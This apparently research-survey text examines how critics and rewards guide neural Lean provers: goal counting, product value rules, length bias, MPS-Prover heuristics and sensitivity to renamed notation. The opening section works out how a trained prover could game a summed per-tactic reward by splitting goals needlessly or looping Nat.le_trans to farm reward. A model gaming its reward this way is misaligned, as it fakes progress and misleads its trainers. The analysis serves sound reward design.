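Ji and colleagues don't state how the rewards for individual tactics combine into one number for the proof. The choice matters a lot.

Suppose training adds them up. A prover that closes a goal directly earns 1. If it first splits the goal into n easy ones, the split earns 0. Closing the first of the n goals earns 1 − (n − 1)/n = 1/n, closing the next earns 1/(n − 1), and so on up to 1 for the last. The total is

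1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n,

which is about 2.08 for n = 4. So the prover doubles its reward by taking five tactics over something it could have done in one.

The total also depends on how the prover arranges the same argument. For the four-part statement A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D, the formula gives:

| Proof | Rewards in order | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong tactic closes everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
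| Split all at once, then close each part | 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| Split off and close one part at a time | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| Split all at once, with a bullet for each part | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

The last row assumes that the counts come from inside the focused blocks and the bullets don't count as tactics. Each part then appears as the only open goal, so closing it scores the full 1. Adding four bullets nearly doubles the total without changing the argument.

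Shared variables make the problem worse. Applying `Nat.le_trans` to 2 ≤ 5 gives a bonus of 0, and closing the first of the three resulting goals with 2 ≤ 2 gives 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. That step sets the shared variable to 2, so the remaining goal is 2 ≤ 5 again. A prover could repeat this as often as the length limit allows, gaining 2/3 each time, and then finish the proof normally. Giving the bonus only for successful proofs wouldn't prevent this, since the proof does succeed.

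Averaging over tactics changes the incentive. Closing the goal directly now earns 1, while splitting it into four and closing them in turn earns 2.08/5, or about 0.42. That favours short proofs with strong tactics, and it penalises necessary preparation such as the first two steps of the proof about the line. (Even the number to divide by is unclear, because Lean's feedback for that proof has four entries for its three tactics.)

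An average can still reward pointless work in longer proofs. Suppose a proof has four preparatory steps and then one tactic that closes the goal, for an average of 1/5. Inserting a useless case split just before the end adds two tactics to the proof and 1/2 to the total reward, so the average rises to 1.5/7, or about 0.21. In general, such a split raises any average below 1/4.

All of this is possible because the formula never goes below zero, so adding goals brings no penalty and removing them later brings a reward. If each tactic instead received the number of goals before it minus the number after it, every complete proof of a single theorem would receive a total of 1 (provided the counts include hidden goals), and extra splits would gain nothing. That reward would still penalize `constructor` for a useful move, though later rewards would offset the penalty.

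These calculations use only the formula, and Ji and colleagues don't report whether the bonus led their model to split goals more often.

### Scoring the goals and multiplying

Scoring each goal separately and multiplying the scores is a better approach than counting open goals. In the HyperTree system, Lample and colleagues treat a goal's score as the probability of proving it. A proof needs all the subgoals, so if success on each is independent of the others, the probability of proving them all is the product of their scores.

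Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024), in *QEDCartographer*, use a product in a prover for Coq, but their scores measure distance. A goal that needs k more tactics has the value γᵏ, where γ is a number below 1. Multiplying the values of several goals therefore adds up their steps. The training target for a goal s is

V(s) = max over tactics of [γ × the product of V(s′) over the new goals s′].

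If a tactic closes the goal, there are no new goals and the product is 1, so a goal one step from completion has the value γ.

The original goal needs three tactics, so with γ = 0.9, as in the paper's worked example, its value is 0.9³ = 0.729. After `constructor`, each half of the running example needs one tactic and has the value 0.9, so the state's value rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After the useless case split on c, each of the two copies has the value 0.729, so the state's value falls to about 0.53. The rule therefore distinguishes the two moves, whereas the number of goals doubles after both.

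If state values are accurate, a prover gains nothing by creating spurious goals. An extra goal that needs k tactics multiplies the state's value by 0.9ᵏ, and proving it only removes that factor, so the prover has used several tactics to return to the value it started with. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid handwritten bonuses for simpler goals, which they warn could teach a prover to run only `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with "False".

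The HyperTree rule has no discount, so it gives less protection against wasted effort. If the prover is certain to prove a goal, it should also be certain to prove four copies of it, so the value is 1 either way. When success is less certain, the independence assumption causes the opposite error. Suppose the prover has a 0.8 chance of proving each of two nearly identical goals. What works on one will probably work on the other, so its chance of proving both may be close to 0.8, but the rule multiplies the two chances and gives 0.64.

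The product of the goals' scores can be badly wrong when the goals share a variable. Applying `Nat.le_trans` to the false statement 5 ≤ 2 produces new goals that include 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2. Each is easy to prove alone, with ?m = 5 for the first and ?m = 2 for the second, so scoring them separately could give a false theorem a value near 1. Both HyperTree and *LeanTree* detect such links and keep the goals together.

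### Where multiplying still goes wrong

The product rule applies only after a tactic has split the goal. Before that, the critic scores x² ≤ 1 ∧ y² ≤ 1 as a single goal. Suppose it has learned that short inequalities usually take one tactic, and gives this goal 0.9 instead of the correct 0.729. If it then scores the two halves correctly, `constructor` seems to lower the value from 0.9 to 0.81. The search would then tend to leave the "and" intact, which is the same mistake that counting goals causes. If the critic scored the unsplit goal too low, splitting it would look better than it is.

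Small errors also build up when there are many goals. If a critic overestimates every goal by one step, four goals that each need one tactic get the value 0.9⁸, or 0.43, instead of 0.9⁴, or 0.66. The combined value then depends on the number of goals, even though that number is not an input to the critic. Färber and colleagues had a severe form of this problem in 2016. When they multiplied estimates of how provable each part of a state was, the result was very often 0, because a single badly rated literal could bring the whole product down. They tried taking the minimum or various kinds of average instead.

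AlphaProof's longest-branch rule also avoids adding up errors across goals, but it undercounts the work that extra goals add. After the useless case split, each copy of the running example is still 2 tactics from the end, so the rule gives the same count as it did for the original goal, even though the prover now has to prove both copies.

The published results don't show how much the product rule alone contributes. On Metamath, a proof system with very simple rules, Lample and colleagues' prover solved 57.4% of test theorems with its critic and 52.2% without it. This comparison tests the critic and the product rule together. *QEDCartographer* proved 21.4% of the test theorems in CoqGym, a large collection of Coq projects, against 19.8% for the earlier prover Proverbot9001, but that comparison also involves a different search method.

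A simple test for the bundling error would be to score a statement A ∧ B, score A and B separately with the same hypotheses, and compare the first score with γ times the product of the other two. When splitting is the best first move, these two values should be equal for an accurate *QEDCartographer*-style critic. If the bundled statement consistently scored higher, the critic would be underestimating the work left in A ∧ B relative to its separate estimates for A and B.

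## When does a shorter goal misreport progress?

When two states each have one open goal, counting goals can't distinguish them, even if one goal prints as a single line and the other as a full page. The state with the shorter goal is usually more promising. But a prover can shorten a goal without getting closer to a proof, and some good steps make the goal longer.

### Why length is a reasonable first guess

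Provers for first-order logic have long used length to guide their search. Many of the strongest, such as Vampire and E, work by contradiction. They negate the theorem, convert it and the axioms into clauses (each a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold), and derive new clauses until they reach the empty clause, which is a contradiction. The main choice is which clause to work on next. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) gives two reasons for preferring clauses with few symbols: short conclusions usually come from short premises, and the empty clause is the shortest. One successful strategy picks ten clauses by size for every one by age.

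Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, trained a neural network to select clauses in Vampire, using inputs that include age and symbol count. With the network, Vampire solved 20% more unseen problems than with the default strategy the network first learned from, so such simple measures are useful but leave a lot of room for improvement.

Picking the wrong short clause does limited damage in these provers because the longer clauses stay available, and the prover eventually reaches them by regularly picking the oldest clause. In Lean, by contrast, a tactic that shortens a goal replaces it with the shorter one, so anything the tactic dropped is missing from that branch of the search.

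*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* reports that failed proofs tended to have more source code around them in most of the seven Lean projects it covers. In one project, Carleson, most theorems with over 40,000 characters of context went unproved. This context is the text of the source file, not the tactic state, and the paper notes that long contexts tend to come with more complex theorems.

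*Planning to Hammer* (2026) describes Quarry, a prover for Rocq. A language model proposes several ways of breaking a theorem into lemmas, and a small linear model estimates how hard each lemma will be for an automatic tool. Nearly all of the linear model's 28 inputs are surface features, such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. Training gave large positive weights to goal size and context size, so the model rates longer lemmas as harder.

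With this ranking, Quarry proved 116 of 258 theorems, against 107 without it. Nineteen of the inputs describe the state after Rocq has moved the lemma's variables and assumptions into the context, and nine describe the lemma as written. Quarry proved about 112 theorems with only the nineteen and about 105 with only the nine, slightly fewer than with no ranking. Both versions express the same problem, so the usefulness of text features seems to depend on how the proof assistant presents the problem.

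A preference for short lemmas could also lead Quarry to favor false ones. Before ranking, Quarry checks that the theorem follows from the proposed lemmas, but not that the lemmas are true. If the language model leaves a necessary hypothesis out of a lemma, the lemma becomes false, but the check can still pass, and the smaller context makes the lemma look easier. The paper doesn't report whether this happens. It does acknowledge the related weakness that the model doesn't unfold definitions, so it can miss difficulty hidden behind them.

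### Good steps that make the text longer

Suppose the running example used a definition, `OnCircle x y`, for x² + y² = 1. The hypothesis would print as `h : OnCircle x y`, and the whole state would have 58 characters. `linarith` can't use `h` in that form, so unfolding the definition is necessary. But unfolding brings back the original 63-character state, and a critic that scores shorter states higher would penalize the step.

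Adding a lemma has the same effect. The tactics `have hx := sq_nonneg x` and `have hy := sq_nonneg y` add the facts that both squares are at least 0, and the text grows from 63 characters to 91. The proof still needs three tactics, but a plain `linarith` now closes each half. The policy no longer has to choose which extra facts to supply, which probably raises its chance of finishing.

Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Hump Problem*, studied this difficulty in a search problem from group theory. A state is a pair of words made of the letters x and y and their inverses, and the aim is to turn the pair into the single letters x and y by a fixed set of moves. Always expanding the shortest pair first is a strong method, but it struggles when the pair has to get longer before it can get shorter. It solved 604 of 1,190 benchmark problems within 10,000 pairs each. Raising the budget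 to 1 million pairs solved only 36 more, and raising it to 10 million solved no others. Some of the 550 unsolved problems may have no solution.

Rewriting a problem in an equivalent form can make goal length a misleading measure of progress. Fagan and colleagues took an easy problem and applied reversible substitutions to its letters. The resulting problems still had short solutions, but these now passed through much longer pairs, and a search that tried the shortest pairs first had trouble finding them.

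They also trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. It solved fewer problems, at most 610 against 640, but on hard problems it usually found shorter solutions, using detours that temporarily lengthen the pair. Its reward depended on length too. At each step before the end, the network lost one point per letter, up to 10. All pairs of ten letters or more therefore incurred the same penalty per step, so a detour from 15 letters to 25 did not increase it. The reward favoured shorter pairs only near the end, where length is the most reliable sign of progress.

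### Ways to shorten the running example

The tactic `set p := x ^ 2` introduces p as a name for x². According to Mathlib's documentation, it replaces the term with the name wherever it can and keeps the definition in the context:

```
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
p : ℝ := x ^ 2
h : p + y ^ 2 = 1
⊢ p ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

This is a display edit. The conclusion is four characters shorter, though the state as a whole is six characters longer because of the new line. If a term of L characters occurs k times, a one-letter name saves k(L − 1) characters, and a definition line like this one costs L + 9. So `set` shortens the state when

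k(L − 1) > L + 9.

A term that occurs twice must have at least 12 characters for `set` to shorten the text. Terms that long are not unusual in real proofs, and `set` can then shorten the text considerably without changing the mathematics.

`generalize x ^ 2 = p at h ⊢` makes the same replacements but throws the definition away:

```
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
p : ℝ
h : p + y ^ 2 = 1
⊢ p ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
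```

Now p can be any real number, so the fact that p ≥ 0 is lost and the goal is false, for example when p = −1 and y² = 2. The last two lines are identical to those after `set`, and the states differ only in the nine characters ` := x ^ 2`.

The search doesn't fail immediately. `constructor` still splits the goal, and `linarith [sq_nonneg y]` still proves p ≤ 1. The search then gets stuck at y² ≤ 1, which it can't prove without knowing that p ≥ 0.

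The table compares several edits. The first column gives the tactics run from the original state, and the character counts again exclude line breaks.

| Tactics | Whole state | Conclusion line | Provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 23 | Yes |
| `set p := x ^ 2` | 69 | 19 | Yes |
| `generalize x ^ 2 = p at h ⊢` | 60 | 19 | No |
| `generalize x ^ 2 = p, y ^ 2 = q at h ⊢` | 54 | 15 | No |
| `generalize hp : x ^ 2 = p at h ⊢` | 74 | 19 | Yes |
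| `have hp := sq_nonneg x` | 77 | 23 | Yes |
| The same `have`, then `generalize x ^ 2 = p at hp h ⊢` | 70 | 19 | Yes |

Every edit that makes the whole state shorter than the original also makes it unprovable. This is partly because the example is so small. With longer terms, a harmless abbreviation would also shorten the state. The last row shows a safe way to generalize, which is to record that x² is at least 0 before replacing x² with p everywhere. The added hypothesis, `hp : 0 ≤ p`, makes the state ten characters longer than the unprovable version in the third row.

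A critic that scores the third row above the original state is over-relying on length.

### Text that the pretty printer leaves out

Lean prints the single symbol ⋯ in place of hidden proofs and deeply nested terms, which can make a state much shorter. In *TryThis uses the '⋯' token from elided proofs*, Goens (2024) asked about a tool whose suggested proofs contained this symbol, and Kyle Miller replied by listing the options responsible. Besides `pp.proofs` and `pp.deepTerms`, these options include `pp.maxSteps`, which makes the pretty printer start omitting terms after processing 5,000 expressions.

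In an editor, hovering over the symbol brings up Lean's reason for the omission. A critic that reads plain text gets only the symbol.

Hiding a proof usually does little harm, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Hiding a deeply nested term can matter much more. Lean nests the sum a₁ + a₂ + ... + a₁₀₀ to the left, so a₁ is 99 levels down. With the default limit of 50 levels, roughly the first half of the sum would print as a single ⋯, and adding fifty more terms at the front would not lengthen the text. Lean's documentation describes an exception for "shallow" terms such as variables and numerals, which print at any depth, so the hidden terms are the larger ones.

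The option `pp.all` is supposed to ensure that different terms print differently. In Lean's source code, it restores the printing of deep terms and proofs but doesn't change the step limit, so a large enough term could still be cut off. It also prints a lot of detail that Lean normally omits, which makes every state longer.

In July 2025 Jason Reed added another case to Goens's discussion. A newer option hides the values of local definitions in some displays, though Lean should show them during a tactic proof. Reed found that a definition's value turned into ⋯ after the tactic `use` and reappeared after the next `let`. Miller, who wrote the feature, explained that some tactics create the wrong kind of metavariable. If the value were hidden this way in the state after `set`, the line for p would read `p : ℝ := ⋯`. The proof would be as easy as before, but a critic couldn't determine from the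 text that p is a square.

No published test seems to cover how ⋯ affects a critic's score.

### How MPS-Prover's critic goes wrong

Liang, Song and colleagues at Tencent describe failures of a working critic in *MPS-Prover* (2025). The critic in their 7-billion-parameter Lean prover predicts the number of tactics left. It follows the coarse-to-fine design of *HunyuanProver*, in which Li and colleagues' critic predicts this number from the printed state, capped at 64.

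Liang and colleagues illustrate three ways for a search guided by such a critic to fail:

- It keeps running similar tactics, because the critic favours them too strongly.
- A tactic simplifies the conditions so far that the goal becomes unprovable.
- A powerful tactic such as `aesop` or `simp_all` runs without making progress.

Lossy edits, such as `generalize`, produce the unprovable states. The paper mentions proof by contradiction as an example of a risky step, which is a little odd, since `by_contra` keeps the negated goal as a hypothesis and so loses nothing.

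Liang and colleagues attribute the critic's bias to its training data, where "safe", widely applicable tactics such as `have`, `aesop` and `simp_all` appear very often in successful proofs. This is plausible, but they don't test it or count how often each failure occurs. They also don't explain how a critic that reads only the state, as in *HunyuanProver*, could favour a tactic. It could favour `simp_all` only by favouring the kind of state that `simp_all` leaves behind, which tends to be simpler and shorter. A learned preference for short states would fit their explanation and help account for why the search accepts oversimplified goals, but the paper has no evidence that separates this preference from other possible causes.

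Liang and colleagues tried one remedy, which was to clean the data by removing steps that left the state unchanged (about 5% of the data) and all theorems with proofs of three steps or fewer. This reduced the compute needed for training but hardly affected the results, with the prover solving 177 of miniF2F's 244 problems with cleaning and 176 without it.

### Handwritten rules alongside the critic

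The other remedy was to stop relying on the critic alone. At each round the search keeps up to four states and samples eight tactics for each, giving up to 32 new states. The critic picks one of these to keep. Three handwritten rules pick one each:

- **Tactic score.** Every tactic has a fixed score from 0 to 6, based on expert judgement. `induction` and `exact` get 6, `clear` gets 2, `norm_num` gets 1, and tactics not in the list get 3.
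- **Fewest cases.** This rule picks the state whose text contains the word "case" the fewest times.
- **Shortest state.** This rule picks the state with the shortest text.

If two of them pick the same state, the search keeps it once.

Suppose the policy proposed four tactics at the start of the running example: `constructor`, `clear hc`, `clear h` and the `generalize` that loses p ≥ 0. The shortest-state rule would pick `clear h`, which is fatal. The fewest-cases rule would reject only `constructor`, the one tactic that makes progress, and leave the other three tied, one harmless and two fatal. The tactic scores would tie `constructor` with `generalize`, at 3 each. So `constructor` would be kept only if the critic picked it or the tie in tactic scores were broken in its favor.

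In the actual tests, though, each rule seemed to help. Liang and colleagues replaced the critic and each rule in turn with a random choice, keeping the budget fixed:

| Choice replaced with a random one | Problems solved, out of 244 |
|---|---|
| None | 177 |
| Critic | 164 |
| Tactic score | 174 |
| Fewest cases | 173 |
| Shortest state | 172 |

The critic matters most. At the smallest budget in the paper, a search guided by the critic alone solved 162 problems, while the full system solved 165 with roughly the same amount of computing. Each of the three rules accounts for three to five solved problems. The paper gives only one figure per setting, so these differences could be partly chance, and the order of the rules means little.

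Rules even cruder than a biased critic can help correct it without being right very often, because a bad pick takes up only one of four places and the critic's own choice stays in the search. The rules do need to make different mistakes from the critic. Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to this greater variety.

That makes the ablation weak evidence about the critic. If the critic just gave shorter text higher scores, it would usually pick the same state as the shortest-state rule, and the rule would add almost nothing. Replacing the rule with a random choice would at least keep an extra state, yet the random choice did slightly worse, which suggests that the critic's picks are often not the shortest states. The critic could still give length too much weight. The paper doesn't report how often the critic and the rule pick the same state, or how many of those shared picks were dead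 ends. Both numbers could be computed from the search logs and could settle part of the question.

The results also don't show that preferring short states is generally safe. MPS-Prover's proofs had a median length of two tactics on 170 problems that it and two other provers all solved, which leaves little room to pass through longer states. The paper also says that the prover has trouble introducing a lemma that needs its own proof, because Lean typically reports an error before the prover can supply that proof. So the system rarely introduces such lemmas, one of the main kinds of step that a preference for short text would wrongly discourage.

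## Does a critic's score depend on familiar notation and names?

Lean allows many ways of writing the same problem, so two states can have the same length and the same number of goals and hypotheses but still look quite different. If most of a critic's training data uses one way, the critic may score the others differently.

### One problem in several printings

Lean's option `pp.notation` determines whether formulas appear with symbols such as + and ≤ or with the names of the underlying functions. With the option off, the start of the running example prints roughly like this:

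```
x y c : Real
hc : LE.le 0 c
h : Eq (HAdd.hAdd (HPow.hPow x 2) (HPow.hPow y 2)) 1
⊢ And (LE.le (HPow.hPow x 2) 1) (LE.le (HPow.hPow y 2) 1)
```

The printed text is now 135 characters long instead of 63, but Lean still stores the same term, and every tactic has the same effect.

A user could also state the theorem like this:

```
x y c : ℝ
hc : c ≥ 0
h : 1 = y ^ 2 + x ^ 2
⊢ 1 ≥ x ^ 2 ∧ 1 ≥ y ^ 2
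```

This version has 63 characters, one goal and two hypotheses, so a critic that used only those counts would give it the same score as the original. The three tactics from the original proof still work, but Lean now stores a different term. Lean defines c ≥ 0 as 0 ≤ c, so unfolding the definition turns one into the other. Turning y² + x² into x² + y² requires the lemma that addition is commutative. `linarith` handles such differences by itself, but a rewriting tactic that looks for x² + y² would find no match here.

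*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. The proof `h.symm`, which reverses an equation, proves a statement containing n + 1, but Lean rejects it when the statement has 1 + n instead.

| Change | Example | What connects the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Notation on or off | `0 ≤ c`, `LE.le 0 c` | Same term |
| New names | `h`, `hsum` | Same term, apart from the labels |
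| New order of hypotheses | `h` before `hc` | Same facts, listed differently |
| Folded definition | `OnCircle x y`, `x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1` | Unfolding a definition |
| Reversed inequality | `0 ≤ c`, `c ≥ 0` | Unfolding a definition |
| Rearranged formula | `x ^ 2 + y ^ 2`, `y ^ 2 + x ^ 2` | A proof |

New notation or names shouldn't affect any tactic, as long as tactics that mention a hypothesis use its new name. Reordering is almost as safe, though a few tactics, such as `rename_i`, refer to hypotheses by position. The changes in the last three rows can break a tactic that worked before, so they can make a proof harder to find for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

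Lean also removes some variation before a critic reads the state. The source code of the running example contains `x^2`, but the state always shows `x ^ 2`. As Olejniczak and colleagues point out, a prover that works from tactic states therefore gets the same input for any two statements that compile to the same state. Differences in names, order and the arrangement of formulas remain.

### Provers that solve one version and not the other

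No published test seems to measure how a proof critic's score changes when a goal's notation or names change. The experiments below test policies, but they are still relevant because many critics are similar language models reading similar text. The results also help determine the correct score, because if rewriting a goal lowers the policy's chance of proving it, the critic should lower its score too.

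Olejniczak and colleagues built a benchmark called miniF2F-rw from the 488 problems of miniF2F. They had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each problem, removed by hand those that made it much simpler or needlessly complicated, and proved in Lean that each remaining version implies the original and follows from it. This left 5,726 statements. They then compared provers on the original problems and on randomly chosen rewrites, with eight attempts per problem:

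| Prover | Validation: original | Validation: rewritten | Test: original | Test: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| The same, reasoning first | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, reasoning first | 81.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 72.9% |
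| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, reasoning first | 73.4% | 70.9% | 68.2% | 66.5% |

Every prover did worse on the rewrites. The drops are generally smaller for models that reason in words before writing the proof, which Olejniczak and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning improves robustness. Testing DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with and without reasoning gave mixed results. Reasoning cut its drop from 7.3 points to 2.2 on the validation problems, but on the test problems the drop was 2.0 points without reasoning and 2.5 with it. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the much larger validation drop without reasoning to the way developers use the validation problems to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that suit the original wording.

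The effects on single problems can be much larger than the averages, in both directions. Some theorems that a prover solved nearly every time were almost never solved after a small rewrite. For others, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewrite.

How much of the drop comes from names is unknown. GPT-5.4 was instructed to keep all names in the first round of rewriting, and only a fifth of the versions then went through a second round that renamed variables and hypotheses. The results don't separate the two groups. Most of the rewrites also change the formulas themselves, for example from x² to x · x, so part of the drop may occur because the proofs really are harder to write.

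The study also contains something close to a critic. To choose among rewrites produced during a proof attempt, Olejniczak and colleagues needed a cheap estimate of the prover's chance of success. They used "theorem surprise", which for a statement T made of l tokens is

ThSur(T) = −(1/l) × the sum of log p(Tᵢ | prompt, T₁, ..., Tᵢ₋₁).

Here p is the probability that the prover, a language model, assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A low surprise value means that the statement looks familiar to the prover. The prover then attempts the original statement and the seven least surprising rewrites.

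DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 66.8% of the test problems when all 64 attempts went to the original and 67.6% when they were split across these eight versions. Goedel-Prover-DPO fell from 59.0% to 57.1% with the split. Without a comparison with a random choice from the same candidates, it isn't clear that familiar versions are easier to prove.

Familiarity is a reasonable way to choose between versions of one problem, because the mathematics is the same in all of them, but it would be a poor way to compare different states. In the running example, the lines that remain after `clear h` are as familiar as before, but the goal is false.

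### Rewrites by experts in MathAdv

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, used fewer problems but changed them more. Mathematicians rewrote 30 undergraduate and graduate problems so that they looked substantially different but needed the same reasoning. For each of 14 systems, the benchmark's results give the number of problems where the system proved only the original and the number where it proved only the rewrite:

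| System | Only the original | Only the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| Six systems built on DeepSeek-Prover or Goedel-Prover | 4 each | 2 each |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 SFT | 2 | 2 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 Base | 0 | 0 |

Eleven systems did better on the originals and none did better on the rewrites, but the counts are tiny. Six coin tosses split 4 to 2 or more unevenly 69% of the time. They split 6 to 0 in either direction only 3% of the time, so Goedel-Prover-V2's result is harder to dismiss as chance, though it is the most extreme of 14. The systems also share test problems, and many share ancestry, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be.

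The rewrites can also add work to a proof. One original problem asks for a proof that the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. Its rewrite asks for a proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. A mathematician knows that these are the same set, but a Lean proof of the second version has to show this or use a lemma that does. A second expert reviewed every problem, but Yuan and colleagues don't report Lean proofs that the paired statements are equivalent.

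InternLM2.5-StepProver, whose critic learned from path pairs and sibling pairs, had a result of 3 to 2. This provides almost no evidence about the critic, because the difference is a single problem and the description of the test doesn't mention whether the critic guided the search.

### Scrambled names

A cleaner test of names changes only the names. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) used the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced characters in the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems, at five levels of scrambling from slight to complete. A proof of the original exercise is still correct after the same replacements, so the logical difficulty doesn't change. Five models tried each of the 68 exercises five times with the original names and five times at each level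 of scrambling.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were significantly less accurate with scrambled names. Accuracy didn't change significantly for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Li classes as reasoning models. This doesn't establish that their accuracy stayed the same, and GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 was not far above the usual threshold of 0.05. All five models took longer to answer, which suggests that they had to work out from the axioms what they would normally have inferred from the names. Partial scrambling sometimes hurt more than complete scrambling, perhaps because half-recognisable names are misleading.

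The models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but the difference between the two groups may still matter for critics. Many critics score a state without reasoning first, so they can't spend extra time on unfamiliar names. This suggests they would behave more like GPT-4o than GPT-5, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### A classifier that relied on variable names

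The clearest evidence of a model using names as a shortcut comes from *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses HolStep, a dataset on which a classifier predicts whether a statement is useful for proving a theorem. Like a progress critic, the classifier reads formulas and outputs a judgement, though it is neither a critic nor a policy.

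Their main model reads each formula as a graph. It replaces every variable name with the same label, merges all occurrences of a variable into one node, and connects that node to the quantifier that introduces it. The graph therefore shows which occurrences belong together without using names. They also trained three variants, and tested all four models on ordinary formulas and on the same formulas with the variable names randomly permuted:

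| Input to the model | Original names | Permuted names |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, with names | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Tree, without names | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Graph, with names | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| Graph, without names | 89.9% | 89.9% |

In a plain tree, names are the only sign that two occurrences are the same variable, so it makes sense that removing them lowers accuracy by 5 points. The third row is more surprising. Permuting the names raised the error rate of the graph model trained with them from 10.2% to 16.5%, even though the graph already contains all the necessary information and the version without names is just as accurate. So a model can come to depend on a shortcut that works equally well on the training data, even when its input contains the right information.

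A critic trained on printed states could easily develop the same habit. People tend to call a natural number `n` and a positivity hypothesis `hpos`, and certain names may appear more often near the end of proofs. It is an open question whether any current critic does this. A modern language model trained on a lot of code may handle renaming better than a small network from 2017.

### Encodings without names

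Designers can also build a system that cannot depend on names. *ENIGMA Anonymous* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2020) does this for E, a prover that searches for a contradiction by deriving new clauses. ENIGMA is a learned system that scores clauses by how likely they are to be useful in the proof. It is therefore closer to a critic than the provers above, although it doesn't estimate the distance to the end of the proof.

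One version of the classifier replaces each symbol with its type and number of arguments. Every function with two arguments becomes `f2`, and every relation between two things becomes `p2`. Consistently renaming all the symbols in a problem therefore doesn't change the classifier's scores, the search, or the proof it finds.

Replacing names with generic labels makes some different symbols identical. Addition and multiplication both become `f2`, so the classifier can't distinguish x + y from x · y. Similarly, ≤ and < both become `p2`, so it can't distinguish 0 ≤ c from 0 < c. To compensate, Jakubův and colleagues added statistics about each clause, such as how many variables it has and how often the most common one occurs, and 22 measurements of the whole problem, including the numbers of goals and axioms. Most of these are also surface features, so removing names led to heavier use of other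 superficial cues.

Their other version is a graph neural network that gives each symbol its own node but no name. Addition and multiplication have separate nodes, and the network has to infer what they do from the clauses in which they occur.

On 57,880 problems from the Mizar library, with ten seconds for each, E solved 14,966 without learning, 24,347 with the best model of the first type, and 23,262 with the best graph network. According to Jakubův and colleagues, these results are comparable to those of the best methods that use names. *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024), a survey, mentions smaller training data as an advantage of merging symbols. *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022) kept the same encoding for problems from the proof assistant Isabelle, and also dropped the names of types, since the encoding would have made them all identical.

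### What names are worth

The names people choose carry information. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* raises the question of whether a learner may assume that `grp_mult` means multiplication in a group, or should treat it as just some function with two arguments. If the assumption is correct, the learner can immediately apply what it has learned from other group theory problems.

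*Passport* (2022) measured how much names help a policy, a model that proposes proof steps, in Coq. It added encodings of the names of definitions, local variables and type constructors to an existing model, and each of the three helped. The resulting model proved 12.7% of the theorems in CoqGym, 38% more than the original model. Part of that gain may come from recognising when the same thing occurs twice, as in the 2017 trees, rather than from what the names mean.

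The names of constants and functions seem to matter a lot. Wang and colleagues' HolStep model reached 81.5% accuracy when it could use only the set of symbols in each formula. Paliwal, Loos and colleagues (2019) found something similar for a prover in the HOL Light proof assistant in *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving*. A model that ignored how the symbols were arranged proved 38.0% of the validation theorems, compared with 32.7% for an earlier network that read each formula as a string and 50.0% for their best graph network.

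Some reliance on familiar notation is justified in a critic. A goal about integrals is probably further from completion than a goal about adding whole numbers, and `∫` is a quick way to tell them apart. Relying on the names of variables and hypotheses is harder to justify, because they can be changed without changing the mathematics.

Removing those names is fairly easy. *LeanTutor* (2026), a tutoring system for Lean proofs, compares states by replacing each variable and hypothesis name with its position in the list. In the running example, x, y, c, `hc` and `h` would become 1 to 5. A critic could read states in this form, but the numbers depend on order, so moving a variable to the top of the list would change several of them. The method also does not replace the names of variables introduced inside a formula, such as the n in "for all n".

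Another option is to train on many versions, as Kripner and Straka did when they shuffled the names and order of hypotheses for NanoProof. *EvolProver* (2025) trains a policy on a wider range of equivalent statements. With 32 attempts per problem, it still solved only 34.0% of the transformed versions of a set of inequality problems, compared with 52.2% of the originals. The transformations preserve the structure of the proof but not strict equivalence, so some of this large gap is probably due to a real difference in difficulty.

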